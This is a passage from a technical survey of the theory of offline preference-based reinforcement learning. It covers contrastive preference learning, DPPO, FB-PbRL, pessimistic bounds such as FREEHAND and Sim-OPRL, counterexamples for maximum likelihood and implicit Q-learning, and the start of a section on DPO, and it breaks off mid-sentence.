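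CPL needs no value estimates because the regret model assumes that the labels already reflect long-term consequences. In the main simulated experiments, Hejna and colleagues computed the labels from the value function and policy of an agent they had trained to a 100% success rate. Human labelers may not judge this way. With human labels, CPL beat reward learning with IQL by 109 points to 89 on one hopping dataset but lost by 48 to 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels fit the regret model poorly because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

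If people judge by immediate reward, CPL can learn short-sighted behavior. For one-step comparisons in the same state, it would learn a policy proportional to exp(r(s, a)/T), which favors an action with a reward of 1 now over one with no immediate reward that leads to a reward of 10. The opposite mismatch, in which a two-stage method assumes reward-based labels but receives regret-based ones, can be harmless. Hejna and colleagues prove that A⋆, used as a reward, has the same maximum-entropy optimal policy as the true reward, so the method can still find the right policy if it fits A⋆ without error.

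### What the theorems about contrastive learning assume

The main theorem is that CPL recovers the maximum-entropy optimal policy from unlimited preferences generated by the regret model, provided that the policy class can represent that optimum and training minimizes the loss exactly. The proof requires the learned policy to predict the right preference probability for every possible pair of segments, including pairs the behavior policy is unlikely to produce.

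The argument works backward from the end of a segment. Take two segments that differ only in their last action. If the learned policy predicts their preference probability correctly, the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities must also be correct. This holds for any two actions in that state, and probabilities add up to 1, so every action's probability in that state must be correct. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier step. This argument works for any positive γ, while the published proof sums over last actions in a way that is valid only when γ = 1 or the segments have one step.

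Unlimited labels don't help if some actions never appear in the comparisons. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with one state and three actions. The data compare only the first two actions, and each wins half the time. The policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimize the loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities.

This example also shows that a bound cannot hold for every minimizer of the loss if it only requires the data to cover one good policy. Suppose the first two actions have reward 1 and the third has reward 0. The data cover the policy that always takes the first action, with a coverage coefficient of 2, yet the two minimizers have average rewards of 1 and 0.2. More comparisons of the first two actions would not remove this difference.

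Hejna and colleagues address the problem by multiplying the losing segment's score by a number b between 0 and 1:

L_b(π) = − Σₘ log σ( T [ Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − b Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) ] ).

Raising the probability of both segments now lowers the loss, which favors policies that stay close to the data. In the three-action example with T = 1, the policy that takes only the compared actions and the one that mostly takes the third both have an original loss of 0.69 per comparison. With b = 0.5, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

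A separate proposition covers this change. For a fixed policy, if two comparisons have the same original loss, the one whose actions are more likely under the policy has the lower modified loss. This is weaker than a performance guarantee because it doesn't bound how far the policy that minimizes L_b falls short of the best one. The recovery theorem doesn't apply to L_b, because the factor b shifts the minimum. If two actions' rewards differ by 1 and T = 1, the optimal policy takes the better one 73% of the time, whereas the policy that minimizes L_b with b = 0.5 takes it about 75% of the time, even with unlimited data.

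Another proposition is that CPL always learns an advantage function that is optimal for some reward. The same is true of any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even an untrained one, because such a policy π is optimal for the reward T log π(a | s). The proposition shows that the learned function is mathematically valid, but it doesn't show how well the policy performs on the intended task.

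A finite-sample theorem for CPL would first need a lower limit on the policy's action probabilities. Without one, a single unanimous comparison can push log-probabilities toward minus infinity, and the curvature constant κ has no upper limit. With that limit and a realizable policy class Π, standard maximum-likelihood theory would bound the squared error in the differences between segments' regrets, averaged over pairs like the stored ones. The bound would shrink roughly like log|Π|/M, where M is the number of comparisons.

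Using that average to bound the policy's performance requires a coverage condition and, if the data cover only some policies, a pessimistic rule for choosing among the remaining candidates. Zhan and colleagues proved a related finite-sample guarantee for comparisons of single actions, where the optimal policy's advantages determine the labels. Their coverage condition applies to pairs of state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. CPL's labels compare whole segments, so they give information only about sums of advantages.

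### Scoring a policy by its distance from the data

Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) doesn't assume that preferences come from returns or regrets. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, train the policy to act more like the preferred segment than like the other one. They define the distance between a policy and a segment τ of k steps as

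d(π, τ) = (1/k) Σₜ E[ ‖ã − aₜ‖ ], with ã drawn from π(· | sₜ).

This is how far, on average, the policy's action lies from the logged action in the same state. The score for a preference of τ⁺ over τ⁻ is

log σ( b · d(π, τ⁻) − d(π, τ⁺) ),

and training maximizes its average. With b = 1, distances of 0.2 and 0.6 from the preferred and the other segment give the same score as distances of 2.2 and 2.6, so a policy can drift away from both segments without penalty. With b = 0.5, the scores are −0.64 and −1.24, which favors the closer policy. Hejna and colleagues adapted their factor b from this one.

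To use unlabeled data, An and colleagues first train a preference predictor. It takes two whole segments and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first, without assigning rewards to single steps. The predictor then labels pairs from the larger dataset, and the policy trains on those labels. Without further constraints, its predictions could differ sharply between two nearly identical segments. An and colleagues therefore add the penalty

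ν · E[ (P̂(τ preferred to τ′) − 0.5)² ],

where P̂ is the predictor's output, τ′ is the segment τ shifted by a few steps along the same trajectory, and ν sets the strength. The penalty pulls predictions for overlapping segments toward a tie.

The policy stage keeps only the predicted winner, so a predicted probability of 51% has the same effect as one of 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not model label noise or the predictor's confidence. They base the score on the idea that good policies should resemble preferred behavior, but do not prove that the highest-scoring policy is near-optimal.

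A small example shows that such a theorem would need additional conditions on the data, even with unlimited error-free labels. Suppose a task has one state and one step, and the logged actions are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with lower numbers always better. In 90% of the comparisons, 1 beats 2, and in the other 10%, 0 beats 1. With b = 0.5, the policy that always chooses 0 has an average score of −0.67, and the policy that always chooses 1 has −0.56, the highest possible. More labels in the same proportions would not change the result. Action 0 is the best and wins every comparison it appears in, but the objective gives more weight to the more common comparison. A guarantee for DPPO would have to restrict how the pairs arise or change the score.

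### Choosing among learned behaviors

Hindsight matching learns to reproduce many kinds of behavior and then uses preferences to choose one. In *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an encoder compresses each trajectory into a vector z, and a policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce the trajectory from z. The method then uses the preference labels to find a vector z⋆ that is close to the vectors of preferred trajectories and far from those of the others. The final policy is π(a | s, z⋆). *Beyond Reward* argues that a vector can carry more information about the task than a single reward number. But the policy trains on the vectors of stored trajectories, and z⋆ may not match any of them. A performance bound would have to limit the resulting error.

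Kang and Oh describe a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues in which a generative model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories, and a policy then imitates the better trajectories that the model generates. A proof for this method would need to show both that the generated trajectories are better and that they are possible in the real environment.

The reward-free representation method FB-PbRL, which Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, introduced, has a more explicit link between behavior and reward. It relies on the successor measure M^π(s, a; s′, a′). This is the expected number of visits to (s′, a′) after taking action a in state s and then following π, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γᵗ. The value function is then

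Q(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a; s′, a′) · r(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). The successor measure depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so a program can learn about it before anyone specifies a task.

FB-PbRL learns two networks, F and B, that output vectors. For each task vector z there is a policy π_z, whose successor measure the networks approximate as F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) times the frequency of (s′, a′) in the data. If z is the average of B(s′, a′)r(s′, a′) over the data, the formula for Q simplifies to

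Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z,

and π_z picks the action with the highest such value. With a known reward, one average therefore yields a policy without further training.

When only preferences are available, Yang, Hsu and colleagues search for z directly. They assume that the reward is linear in B, meaning r(s, a) = B(s, a) · ψ for some vector ψ. Training keeps the average of BBᵀ over the data close to the identity matrix, which makes z and ψ nearly equal. The preference loss becomes

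L(z) = − Σₘ log σ( z · [B̄(τₘ⁺) − B̄(τₘ⁻)] ),

where B̄ averages B over a segment. If B stays fixed, this loss is convex in z, which typically has a few hundred entries. Yang, Hsu and colleagues describe the method as learning no reward model. But B(s, a) · z is in effect a linear reward model whose features come from reward-free data.

This linearity lets them reuse the 2023 theory of Zhu and colleagues for linear rewards and state a finite-sample bound. Let M be the number of comparisons and d the dimension of z. Let c measure how well the comparisons cover the feature space: it is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, where φ is the difference between the two segments' summed features. The proposition states that, for any constant u > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall from the best policy is of the order of

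(1/(c + u)) · √( d log(1/δ)/M + u ) + ε_FB.

Here ε_FB is the most that a policy π_z can lose when z is computed from a known reward. The formula can't be right for every u. A very large u would make the first term vanish, so a single comparison would be enough to come within about ε_FB of the best policy. The steps in the proof sketch instead lead to

√( (d log(1/δ)/M + u) / (c + u) ) + ε_FB,

up to factors for the discount and the curvature of the sigmoid. If c is positive, choosing a small u gives the usual rate of 1/√M.

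But c may well be zero. If the features can represent a constant reward, comparisons of equally long segments don't depend on it. Then φ is zero in that direction, so c is zero and the first term no longer shrinks with more labels. If all episodes have the same length, removing that direction from the analysis would solve this part of the problem. But the comparisons would still have to vary in every other direction of the feature space, including those that don't matter for the best policy.

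The result also takes ε_FB as given. A complete sample-complexity bound would have to include how much reward-free data makes F and B accurate enough, and allow for true rewards that aren't exactly linear in B. The proof applies only when F and B stay fixed during the search for z, but the full method fine-tunes them together with z and uses cosine similarity instead of the inner product in its loss. The version closest to the theorem performs considerably worse than the full method. With 2,000 labeled pairs, fine-tuning raised the average score from 533 to 763 on four simulated walker tasks and from 69 to 571 on four navigation tasks.

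## How is a bound proved, and why were the first provable algorithms impractical?

FB-PbRL's bound relies on Zhu and colleagues' theory of linear rewards, which is also the simplest full example of how pessimism leads to a guarantee. FREEHAND extends the argument to very general classes of rewards, but its last step is a search that nobody can carry out with neural networks.

### An ellipsoid of plausible rewards

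Suppose the reward is θ⋆ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of d known features and θ⋆ is a list of d unknown weights. In the basic version, episodes have one step, and a labeler compares two actions in the same state. Let xₘ be the difference between the two actions' features in pair m, and let Σ be the average of xₘxₘᵀ over all M pairs. This matrix records how much the comparisons vary in each direction of the feature space. If θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ

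(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ⋆) ≤ f²,

where f is of the order of κ √((d + log(1/δ)) / M). The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions where the comparisons vary a lot and wide where they vary little. (The full version adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, to handle directions in which the comparisons don't vary at all.)

The learner judges each policy by the worst weights in the ellipsoid. Let φ̄(π) be the average features of the actions that π takes, and let v be a fixed reference vector. The worst case then has a closed form:

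min over θ of θ · (φ̄(π) − v) = θ̂ · (φ̄(π) − v) − f ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ̄(π) − v)‖.

For example, suppose each comparison varies one of two features by one unit, the first feature in 99% of comparisons and the second in 1%. Let θ̂ be (0.5, 0.8) and f be 0.1. An action that exceeds v by one unit of the first feature has an estimated value of 0.5 and a penalty of about 0.1. One that exceeds v by one unit of the second has an estimated value of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1/√0.01 = 1. Subtracting the penalties gives 0.4 for the first action and −0.2 for the second, so the learner ranks the first higher.

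Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy with the best worst case falls short of π⋆ by at most the order of

κ √((d + log(1/δ)) / M) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ̄(π⋆) − v)‖.

The last factor measures coverage of only the best policy. In the example, it is about 1 if the first action is best and 10 if the second is. Since the error shrinks like 1/√M, the second case needs about a hundred times as many labels to reach the same error.

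The bound includes a reference vector v because comparisons depend only on differences between feature vectors. For example, comparing two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) provides no information about the weight of the first feature, so the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large when v = 0. With v = (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the factor is at most 1. A good choice for v is the most common feature vector in the data.

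No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the coverage factor is at most Λ and M is large enough, every algorithm falls short by at least the order of Λ√(d/M) on some task. This lower bound matches the upper bound's dependence on d, M and Λ, but not on κ.

For tasks with many steps, the method adds up the features along each trajectory and assumes the learner knows the dynamics P⋆. If the task has few enough states to list in a table, φ̄(π) depends linearly on how often π visits each state-action pair, so standard convex optimization can find the best policy. Neural networks don't fit this theory, because their features change during training. Zhu and colleagues also analyzed rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, but the error bound for these rewards contains a term that doesn't shrink with more comparisons.

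### From weights to likelihoods

Zhan and colleagues got around this problem by defining the plausible rewards through the likelihood of the labels instead of the distance between weights. When the dynamics are known, FREEHAND has three steps:

1. Find the reward r̂ in the class R with the highest log-likelihood ℓ(r), which is the log-probability of all M labels under r.
2. Keep the set R̂ of all rewards in R with ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − ζ. The slack ζ is a constant times log(|R|/δ).
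3. Return the policy π̂ that maximizes the minimum, over r in R̂, of V_r(π) − V_r(μ).

Here μ can be any reference distribution over trajectories, but the distribution behind the data is the natural choice.

Suppose a labeler prefers trajectory A to trajectory B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The most likely difference in returns is 0.99. With the slack ζ = 3, the set R̂ contains every reward for which the difference is between about 0.46 and 1.57. With the same proportion of votes in 400 comparisons, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.3. For two trajectories that nobody compared, even indirectly, R̂ allows every difference that the class R allows.

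Without the reference, the worst case can depend on the absolute level of the rewards. Suppose the data compare only A and B, equally often, and the reward class contains only r⋆ and r′. Both score A one point higher than B, so we can't tell them apart however many labels we collect.

| Trajectory | Return under r⋆ (the truth) | Return under r′ | Worst case | Worst case minus the data's average |
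|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

A learner that maximizes the worst-case return chooses C, the worst trajectory, because r′ happens to assign low returns to A and B. If the learner first subtracts the data's average return, which is 4.5 under r⋆ and 0.5 under r′, the two rewards agree about A and B, and it chooses A.

### The proof, step by step

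Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues compares π̂ with any target policy π_tar, which may be the best one. It assumes that R contains the true reward and that returns lie between 0 and r_max. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π_tar) − V(π̂) ≤ c · C_r · κ · √( log(|R|/δ) / M ),

where c is an unspecified constant and C_r is the finer coverage coefficient mentioned earlier. The argument is short enough to follow in full for a finite class R.

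The proof begins by showing that R̂ contains the true reward r⋆. For any fixed reward r, the ratio of the observed labels' probability under r to their probability under r⋆ is 1 on average if labelers follow r⋆. For a single pair, this average is the sum over both possible labels of P_{r⋆}(label) · P_r(label)/P_{r⋆}(label), which simplifies to the sum of P_r over the two labels, or 1. Because the ratio is nonnegative and has mean 1, it exceeds 2|R|/δ with probability at most δ/(2|R|). Across all |R| rewards, including r̂, the ratio therefore stays below 2|R|/δ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Then ℓ(r̂) − ℓ(r⋆) ≤ log(2|R|/δ), so a slack of that size keeps r⋆ in the set. For a million candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the slack is about 17.5.

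Next, every reward in R̂ must predict preferences well on pairs like those in the data. If a reward's predicted probabilities have mean squared error e, then with high probability its log-likelihood is lower than that of r⋆ by an amount that grows like M · e. Rewards in R̂ are within the slack, so their e is at most of order log(|R|/δ)/M.

Since the sigmoid's slope is at least 1/κ, an error of p in a predicted probability corresponds to an error of at most κp in the return difference. Every reward in R̂, not only the best-fitting one, therefore satisfies the reward-model bound from the first section, with a mean squared error in return differences of at most order κ² log(|R|/δ) / M.

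That bound averages over pairs like those in the data, so the proof still needs pessimism to control the learned policy's errors elsewhere. Write S_r(π) for V_r(π) − V_r(μ), and W(π) for the minimum of S_r(π) over R̂. Then

V(π_tar) − V(π̂) = S_{r⋆}(π_tar) − S_{r⋆}(π̂) ≤ S_{r⋆}(π_tar) − W(π̂) ≤ S_{r⋆}(π_tar) − W(π_tar).

The first inequality holds because r⋆ is in R̂, so the worst-case score of π̂ can't exceed its true score. The second holds because π̂ has the highest worst-case score of all policies. The final expression involves only the target policy. If the learner instead maximized the predicted return, the proof would also have to bound the error of r̂ on the learned policy π̂, which generally requires data covering every policy the learner might choose.

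The last step is to bound the error of a single reward from R̂ on pairs with one trajectory from π_tar and one from μ. C_r is the largest possible ratio between the average error on such pairs and the root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data, so multiplying the root-mean-square bound by C_r completes the proof.

If π_tar is μ, C_r is zero, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy is no worse than the policy that generated the data. This holds for any number of labels, even when the data cover no good policy. For linear rewards, the theorem recovers the bound of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

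The bound can still require very many labels. In the coin-tossing example with 25 steps, C_r is about 3.5, and if returns range from 0 to 6, κ is about 405. With a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound requires about 140 million labeled pairs. The κ² term contributes a factor of about 164,000. Experiments typically use hundreds or thousands of labels.

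### When the dynamics are unknown

An offline learner usually doesn't know P⋆. The second version of FREEHAND fits the dynamics by maximum likelihood as well, separately for each step of the episode, and keeps every candidate whose likelihood is within a slack of the best. It then maximizes

the minimum, over r in R̂ and P in P̂, of V_{r,P}(π) − V_r(μ),

where P̂ is the set of plausible dynamics and V_{r,P} is the value computed with reward r and dynamics P. Theorem 4 adds a second term to the bound:

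V(π_tar) − V(π̂) ≤ c · C_r · κ · √( log(|R|/δ) / M ) + c · H · r_max · C_P · √( log(H|P|/δ) / M ),

where |P| is the size of the largest class of dynamics for any one step. The factor H comes from replacing the true dynamics with a candidate one step at a time. Each replacement changes the target policy's value by at most r_max times the average error in the next-state probabilities, and there are H replacements.

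C_P compares errors in the dynamics under the target policy with errors in the data, one step at a time, so it doesn't require whole trajectories to match. C_r does depend on whole trajectories, and a later section explains why FREEHAND can't generally avoid this. The guarantee of doing no worse than the data also weakens, because the second term remains when π_tar is μ.

### Why nobody can run the search

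FREEHAND's first step, fitting r̂, is ordinary training. The difficulty is in the last step, which Zhan and colleagues themselves call "computationally hard in general."

Even scoring a single policy requires finding the worst reward and dynamics among all that fit the data. With neural networks, nobody can list these candidates, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. Dynamic programming, the usual shortcut in reinforcement learning, doesn't apply here because it works backward through the episode and solves one state at a time, while the slack limits the total loss of likelihood over the whole dataset. A candidate can concentrate its errors in the states that a particular policy visits, as long as it fits well elsewhere, so the worst case in one state depends on the others.

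The learner must then repeat this for every policy. FREEHAND's policies may also depend on the whole history, which makes the search far larger. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are about a million deterministic Markov policies. A history-dependent policy must choose an action at each of 699,050 possible histories, so there are 2^699,050 deterministic history-dependent policies.

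An approximate search would be good enough if one could bound its error. If the computed worst case is too high by at most η, and the chosen policy is within η′ of the best computed score, the guarantee worsens by only η + η′. For neural networks, no one knows how to keep these two numbers small.

Zhan and colleagues suggest a Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the strict limit on the likelihood with a price for losing it. For known dynamics, the problem becomes

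max over π, min over r, of V_r(π) − V_r(μ) − β ℓ(r).

A large β keeps the minimizing reward close to the maximum-likelihood fit and leaves little pessimism, while a small β means the minimizing reward can contradict the labels to give π a low value. A policy network and a reward network can then be trained with alternating gradient steps in opposite directions. The policy's gradient is computed from trajectories sampled under the current policy, and the reward's gradient is computed from those trajectories, the stored trajectories and the labels.

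The relaxation drops several conditions that the theorem needs. Theorem 1 prescribes ζ up to a constant, but not β, and when the reward class is a neural network, there may be no β that reproduces a given ζ. Alternating gradient steps may also cycle, or settle at a point that isn't the best worst case. The relaxed version samples new trajectories from the true dynamics, which an offline learner can't do. Sampling from a fitted model instead would require pessimism about the model as well. The paper reports no experiments with the relaxation. Kang and Oh's 2025 algorithm, which a later section covers, turns a related two-player game into a method with a bound.

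The search is unnecessary if labelers compare single actions by their long-term value under optimal behavior. Zhan and colleagues then fit the optimal advantage function by maximum likelihood and choose the action with the highest estimate in each state, with no worst-case calculation. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits, and in those states, one of the two compared actions must range over all the alternatives. The theorem also requires that near-ties between the best action and others be rare. If the best action always leads by a fixed margin, the number of labels grows only like 1/ε. The obstacle in this case is the assumption that people compare actions this way, which is much like the assumption CPL makes.

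### Asking about simulated behavior

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues replaced the search over sets with penalties that ordinary software can compute in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Like OPRIDE, their method, Sim-OPRL, has a fixed log of behavior but can request new labels. It generates the pairs to be labeled in a simulator learned from the log, rather than choosing them from the log itself.

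Each round has four steps:

1. For every reward that still fits the labels, find the policy that is best for it in a pessimistic version of the simulator.
2. Among these policies, choose the two whose trajectories lead to the most disagreement between the rewards about which one a person would prefer.
3. Run both policies in the simulator and ask a person to compare the results.
4. Refit the rewards.

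This rule explores where the reward is uncertain but avoids behavior that the simulator can't predict. It makes no queries about trajectories that are bad under every plausible reward.

The final policy maximizes, in the simulator, the average sum of

r̂(s, a) − λ_R u_R(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a).

Here u_R is the largest difference between plausible rewards for one step. The other penalty, u_T, is r_max times the largest distance between the next-state probabilities of two plausible models. If one model gives a drawer a 90% chance of opening and another gives it 60%, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and with r_max = 10 the penalty is 6. The penalties are fixed before policy learning starts, so any standard algorithm can then learn the policy. Pace and colleagues prove that with both λs at 1, the penalized value never exceeds the true value if the plausible sets contain the true reward and dynamics.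 But adding up a separate worst case for every step can be far more pessimistic than using a single worst reward and model, as FREEHAND does.

The penalized objective also lacks a reference, although the proof of the method's guarantee includes one. In the example with trajectories A, B and C, the rewards r⋆ and r′ differ by 4 on A and B and by 0 on C, so the penalty would favor C. Sim-OPRL can correct this, unlike a method with a fixed set of labels, because its next query would compare A, which is best under r⋆, with C, which is best under r′.

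Its theorem bounds the shortfall by the second term of FREEHAND's Theorem 4, with the number of logged transitions in place of M, plus

2κ √( c log(|R|/δ) / K ),

where K is the number of queries. This last term contains no coverage coefficient, because the method generates the trajectories it needs. As stated, however, the bound can't hold for every class of rewards. Suppose a one-step task has a million actions, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay 0, and R contains one reward for each possibility. Since log|R| is only about 14, the required number of queries would barely grow with the number of actions. But a label carries information only if the paying action is one of the two compared, so any method may need hundreds of thousands of queries to find it. The proof goes wrong where it bounds the average uncertainty on pairs that people have already compared and applies the result to the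 next pair, which the method selects for being the most uncertain. A correct bound would need an additional factor like the Eluder dimension in OPRIDE's.

The theorem does point to a useful trade-off between simulator error and labels. If simulator errors already account for ε_T of the shortfall, the number of labels needed to reach a total shortfall of ε grows like 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε = 0.5, lowering ε_T from 0.3 to 0.1 cuts the number of labels to a quarter. In a five-state task, Pace and colleagues found that a larger log reduced the number of queries needed.

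The experiments used five networks, trained on different resamples of the data, in place of each plausible set. The λs were chosen by hand because nobody can compute the values the theory requires. Where data are scarce, all five networks can make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty then vanishes where it is most needed. The table gives the number of queries each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, with returns scaled from 0 to 100. The last column is for a method that can interact with the real environment.

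| Task | OPRL, most uncertain stored pairs | Sim-OPRL | With access to the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state task | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with obstacles | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The sepsis result is the most striking, but the task has only 1,440 states, and the log holds 10,000 episodes from a nearly optimal policy. On the running task, Sim-OPRL's advantage depends on the data. With 30 queries on random data, it scored 49 and OPRL scored 47, a difference well within the error margins. With the same number of queries on data that included expert behavior, the scores were 80 and 72. All labels came from the tasks' true rewards, so the experiments don't show how well people can judge simulated trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible.

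## Why does the proof not carry over to the popular methods?

Part of FREEHAND's proof applies to the common two-stage method. If the reward class contains the true reward, maximum likelihood estimates return differences accurately on pairs like those in the data. The rest of the proof depends on a pessimistic choice of policy, which the popular methods replace with something easier to compute. A counterexample rules out a comparable guarantee for some of these replacements. The others may have one, but existing arguments don't prove it.

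### One lucky comparison

Suppose a task has one step and three actions, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1. The data contain 10,000 comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of C with B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C wins its only comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%.

If C wins, the likelihood keeps rising as C's estimated lead over B grows, so maximum likelihood sets that lead to the largest value the reward class allows. If the limit is 4, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are about 0.5, 0 and 4. A learner that maximizes the fitted reward then picks C and loses 1.5 points compared with A. Another million comparisons of A with B would leave the estimate for C unchanged, so the expected loss stays at about 0.4.

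A pessimistic learner avoids this mistake. With a slack of ζ = 3, C scores almost 3 points below B under some plausible rewards, while A scores at least 0.45 above B under all of them. The learner therefore chooses A, which has the best worst case.

Zhu and colleagues' failure theorem uses the same mechanism. Its example has four actions, with features (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), plus a third feature that is always zero. The true weights on the first two features are −1 and 0.1, so the rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between the first two actions and one is between the second and third. The second action has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the estimated first weight is positive, so the first action appears better than the fourth, which has the highest true reward.

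The fourth action never appears in a comparison, but its lead over the third equals the first action's lead over the second, which the data measure n − 1 times. The data therefore cover the best policy well, which is why the pessimistic method succeeds on this task. The example rules out a general bound based on single-policy coverage for methods that maximize the fitted reward exactly.

IQL reduces the problem because its policy step doesn't maximize exactly. If training fully minimizes the policy loss, the probability of action a is proportional to μ(a | s) exp(βQ(s, a)). In a one-step task, Q is just the fitted reward. At β = 3, the exponential factor for the rare action C is e¹², which gives C a probability of 75%. With a million comparisons of A and B instead of 10,000, that probability falls to 3%. But at this β, the learner would take A only about 82% of the time even if the fitted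 rewards were right. Raising β to 6 would favor A more over B, but it would also raise C's probability to over 99%, even with a million comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues list IQL among the heuristics people use to approximate pessimism with neural networks, but IQL guards only against errors about actions missing from the log.

### When maximum likelihood is enough

Plain maximum likelihood does work if the data cover every policy the learner might choose. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the best policy for the fitted reward then satisfies

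V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≲ H^(3/2) r_max e^(2r_max) · √( C log(|R|/δ) / M ),

where r_max is the largest possible return and C is the larger of the per-step coverage coefficients of π⋆ and π̂. (The next section explains why per-step coverage can be enough.) Since nobody knows π̂ in advance, a bound that holds before training must assume coverage of all policies.

The three-action example is consistent with this theorem. C accounts for one of the 20,002 logged actions, so the policy that always takes C has a coverage coefficient of 20,002, about twice the number of comparisons. Adding comparisons of A with B raises M and the coefficient together, so the bound never shrinks.

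Jia and colleagues also show that any offline learner that comes within ε_alg of the best policy for the reward it receives adds only about ε_alg to the shortfall. Fitted Q-iteration, a classical method that repeatedly fits Q to temporal-difference targets, is one suitable learner. It has a finite-sample guarantee under all-policy coverage and conditions on the function class such as Bellman completeness. The two-stage approach can therefore have a complete bound if one accepts these conditions and uses a learner with its own guarantee.

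### Rewards for single steps

Temporal-difference training uses a reward for every step, but comparisons measure only differences between the total rewards of trajectories, which don't always determine the reward at each step. Suppose a task has two steps, with one state at each step and two actions, X and Y. One demonstrator always chooses X and the other always chooses Y, so the log contains only the first two trajectories in the table.

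| Trajectory | True step rewards | True return | Alternative step rewards | Alternative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Y, Y | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| X, Y | 3, 1 | 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Y, X | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 3 | 4 |

Both rewards predict every label equally well. If maximum likelihood happens to select the alternative, a temporal-difference learner will choose Y and then X, the worst trajectory, even though each action makes up half of the log at each step. If these are the only two candidate rewards, FREEHAND chooses X twice, which has a return of 3 under both.

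The ambiguity arises because each demonstrator repeats one action. If a single Markov policy had picked X half the time at each step, all four trajectories would appear in the data, and comparisons would distinguish the two rewards.

Another ambiguity remains no matter what data is used. Adding 5 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 5 at the second leaves all returns unchanged. This shift is harmless because it affects all actions at a step equally. But a value function that fits the shifted reward perfectly has a Bellman error of 5 at both steps under the true reward. The standard proof step that requires a small squared Bellman error under the true reward therefore fails, even though the resulting policy is optimal.

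Kang and Oh (2026) make this point, calling the squared Bellman error "not compatible with PbRL" (preference-based reinforcement learning). Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the proof into two parts. The first requires the learner to do well only on the fitted reward, and the second compares policy values under the fitted and true rewards. The mismatch therefore rules out one route to a proof but doesn't show that temporal-difference methods fail.

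Kang and Oh instead change the loss. Their value alignment loss adds up the Bellman errors along each of two trajectories and penalizes the squared difference between the two sums. In the shifted example, the errors of 5 and −5 cancel within each trajectory. To test the new loss separately, they put it into IQL and two other offline algorithms, XQL and TD3+BC. With 1,000 labels on eight robot-arm tasks, overall success rose for all three.

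The paper suggests that temporal-difference training amplifies reward errors as it passes them from step to step, while the paper's new loss spreads them over the whole trajectory. The experiment measured success rates, not how errors spread, so it supports the new loss more than it supports this explanation.

### What a bound for implicit Q-learning would need

IQL would have no general bound at its usual settings even with the true rewards. Suppose a program first goes left or right, and the log contains both choices equally often. On the left, every action gives a reward of 6. On the right, one of two actions gives 10 and the other gives 0, and the behavior policy takes the better one 10% of the time. The best policy goes right and gets 10.

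With α = 0.9, IQL assigns a value of 5 to the state on the right and 6 to the one on the left. At β = 3, the learned policy goes left about 95% of the time and earns about 6.2 on average. These numbers are for unlimited data and exact training, and no policy has a coverage coefficient above 20. So even all-policy coverage can't guarantee a near-optimal policy when α is fixed.

Any α above about 0.93 solves this particular task. If the behavior policy took the good action only 1% of the time, α would have to exceed 0.993. A general bound would therefore need α to approach 1 as the data grow, at a rate that depends on how rare the good actions are. Its proof would also have to show that V and Q stay accurate for α near 1 when they are learned from finite data with a large function class. The limit theorem by Kostrikov and colleagues doesn't cover this accuracy requirement. The example doesn't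 rule out a bound for IQL with a growing α.

### What direct preference optimization can guarantee

Researchers have studied direct preference optimization (DPO) in more detail than the other direct methods, mostly for language models. They treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. The aim is to maximize the average reward minus T times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

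KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

Here π_ref is a reference model, which usually also generates the responses that people compare. The best policy for this objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/T), the same form as IQL's policy step. Solving for r and substituting, as in the derivation of CPL, gives the DPO loss

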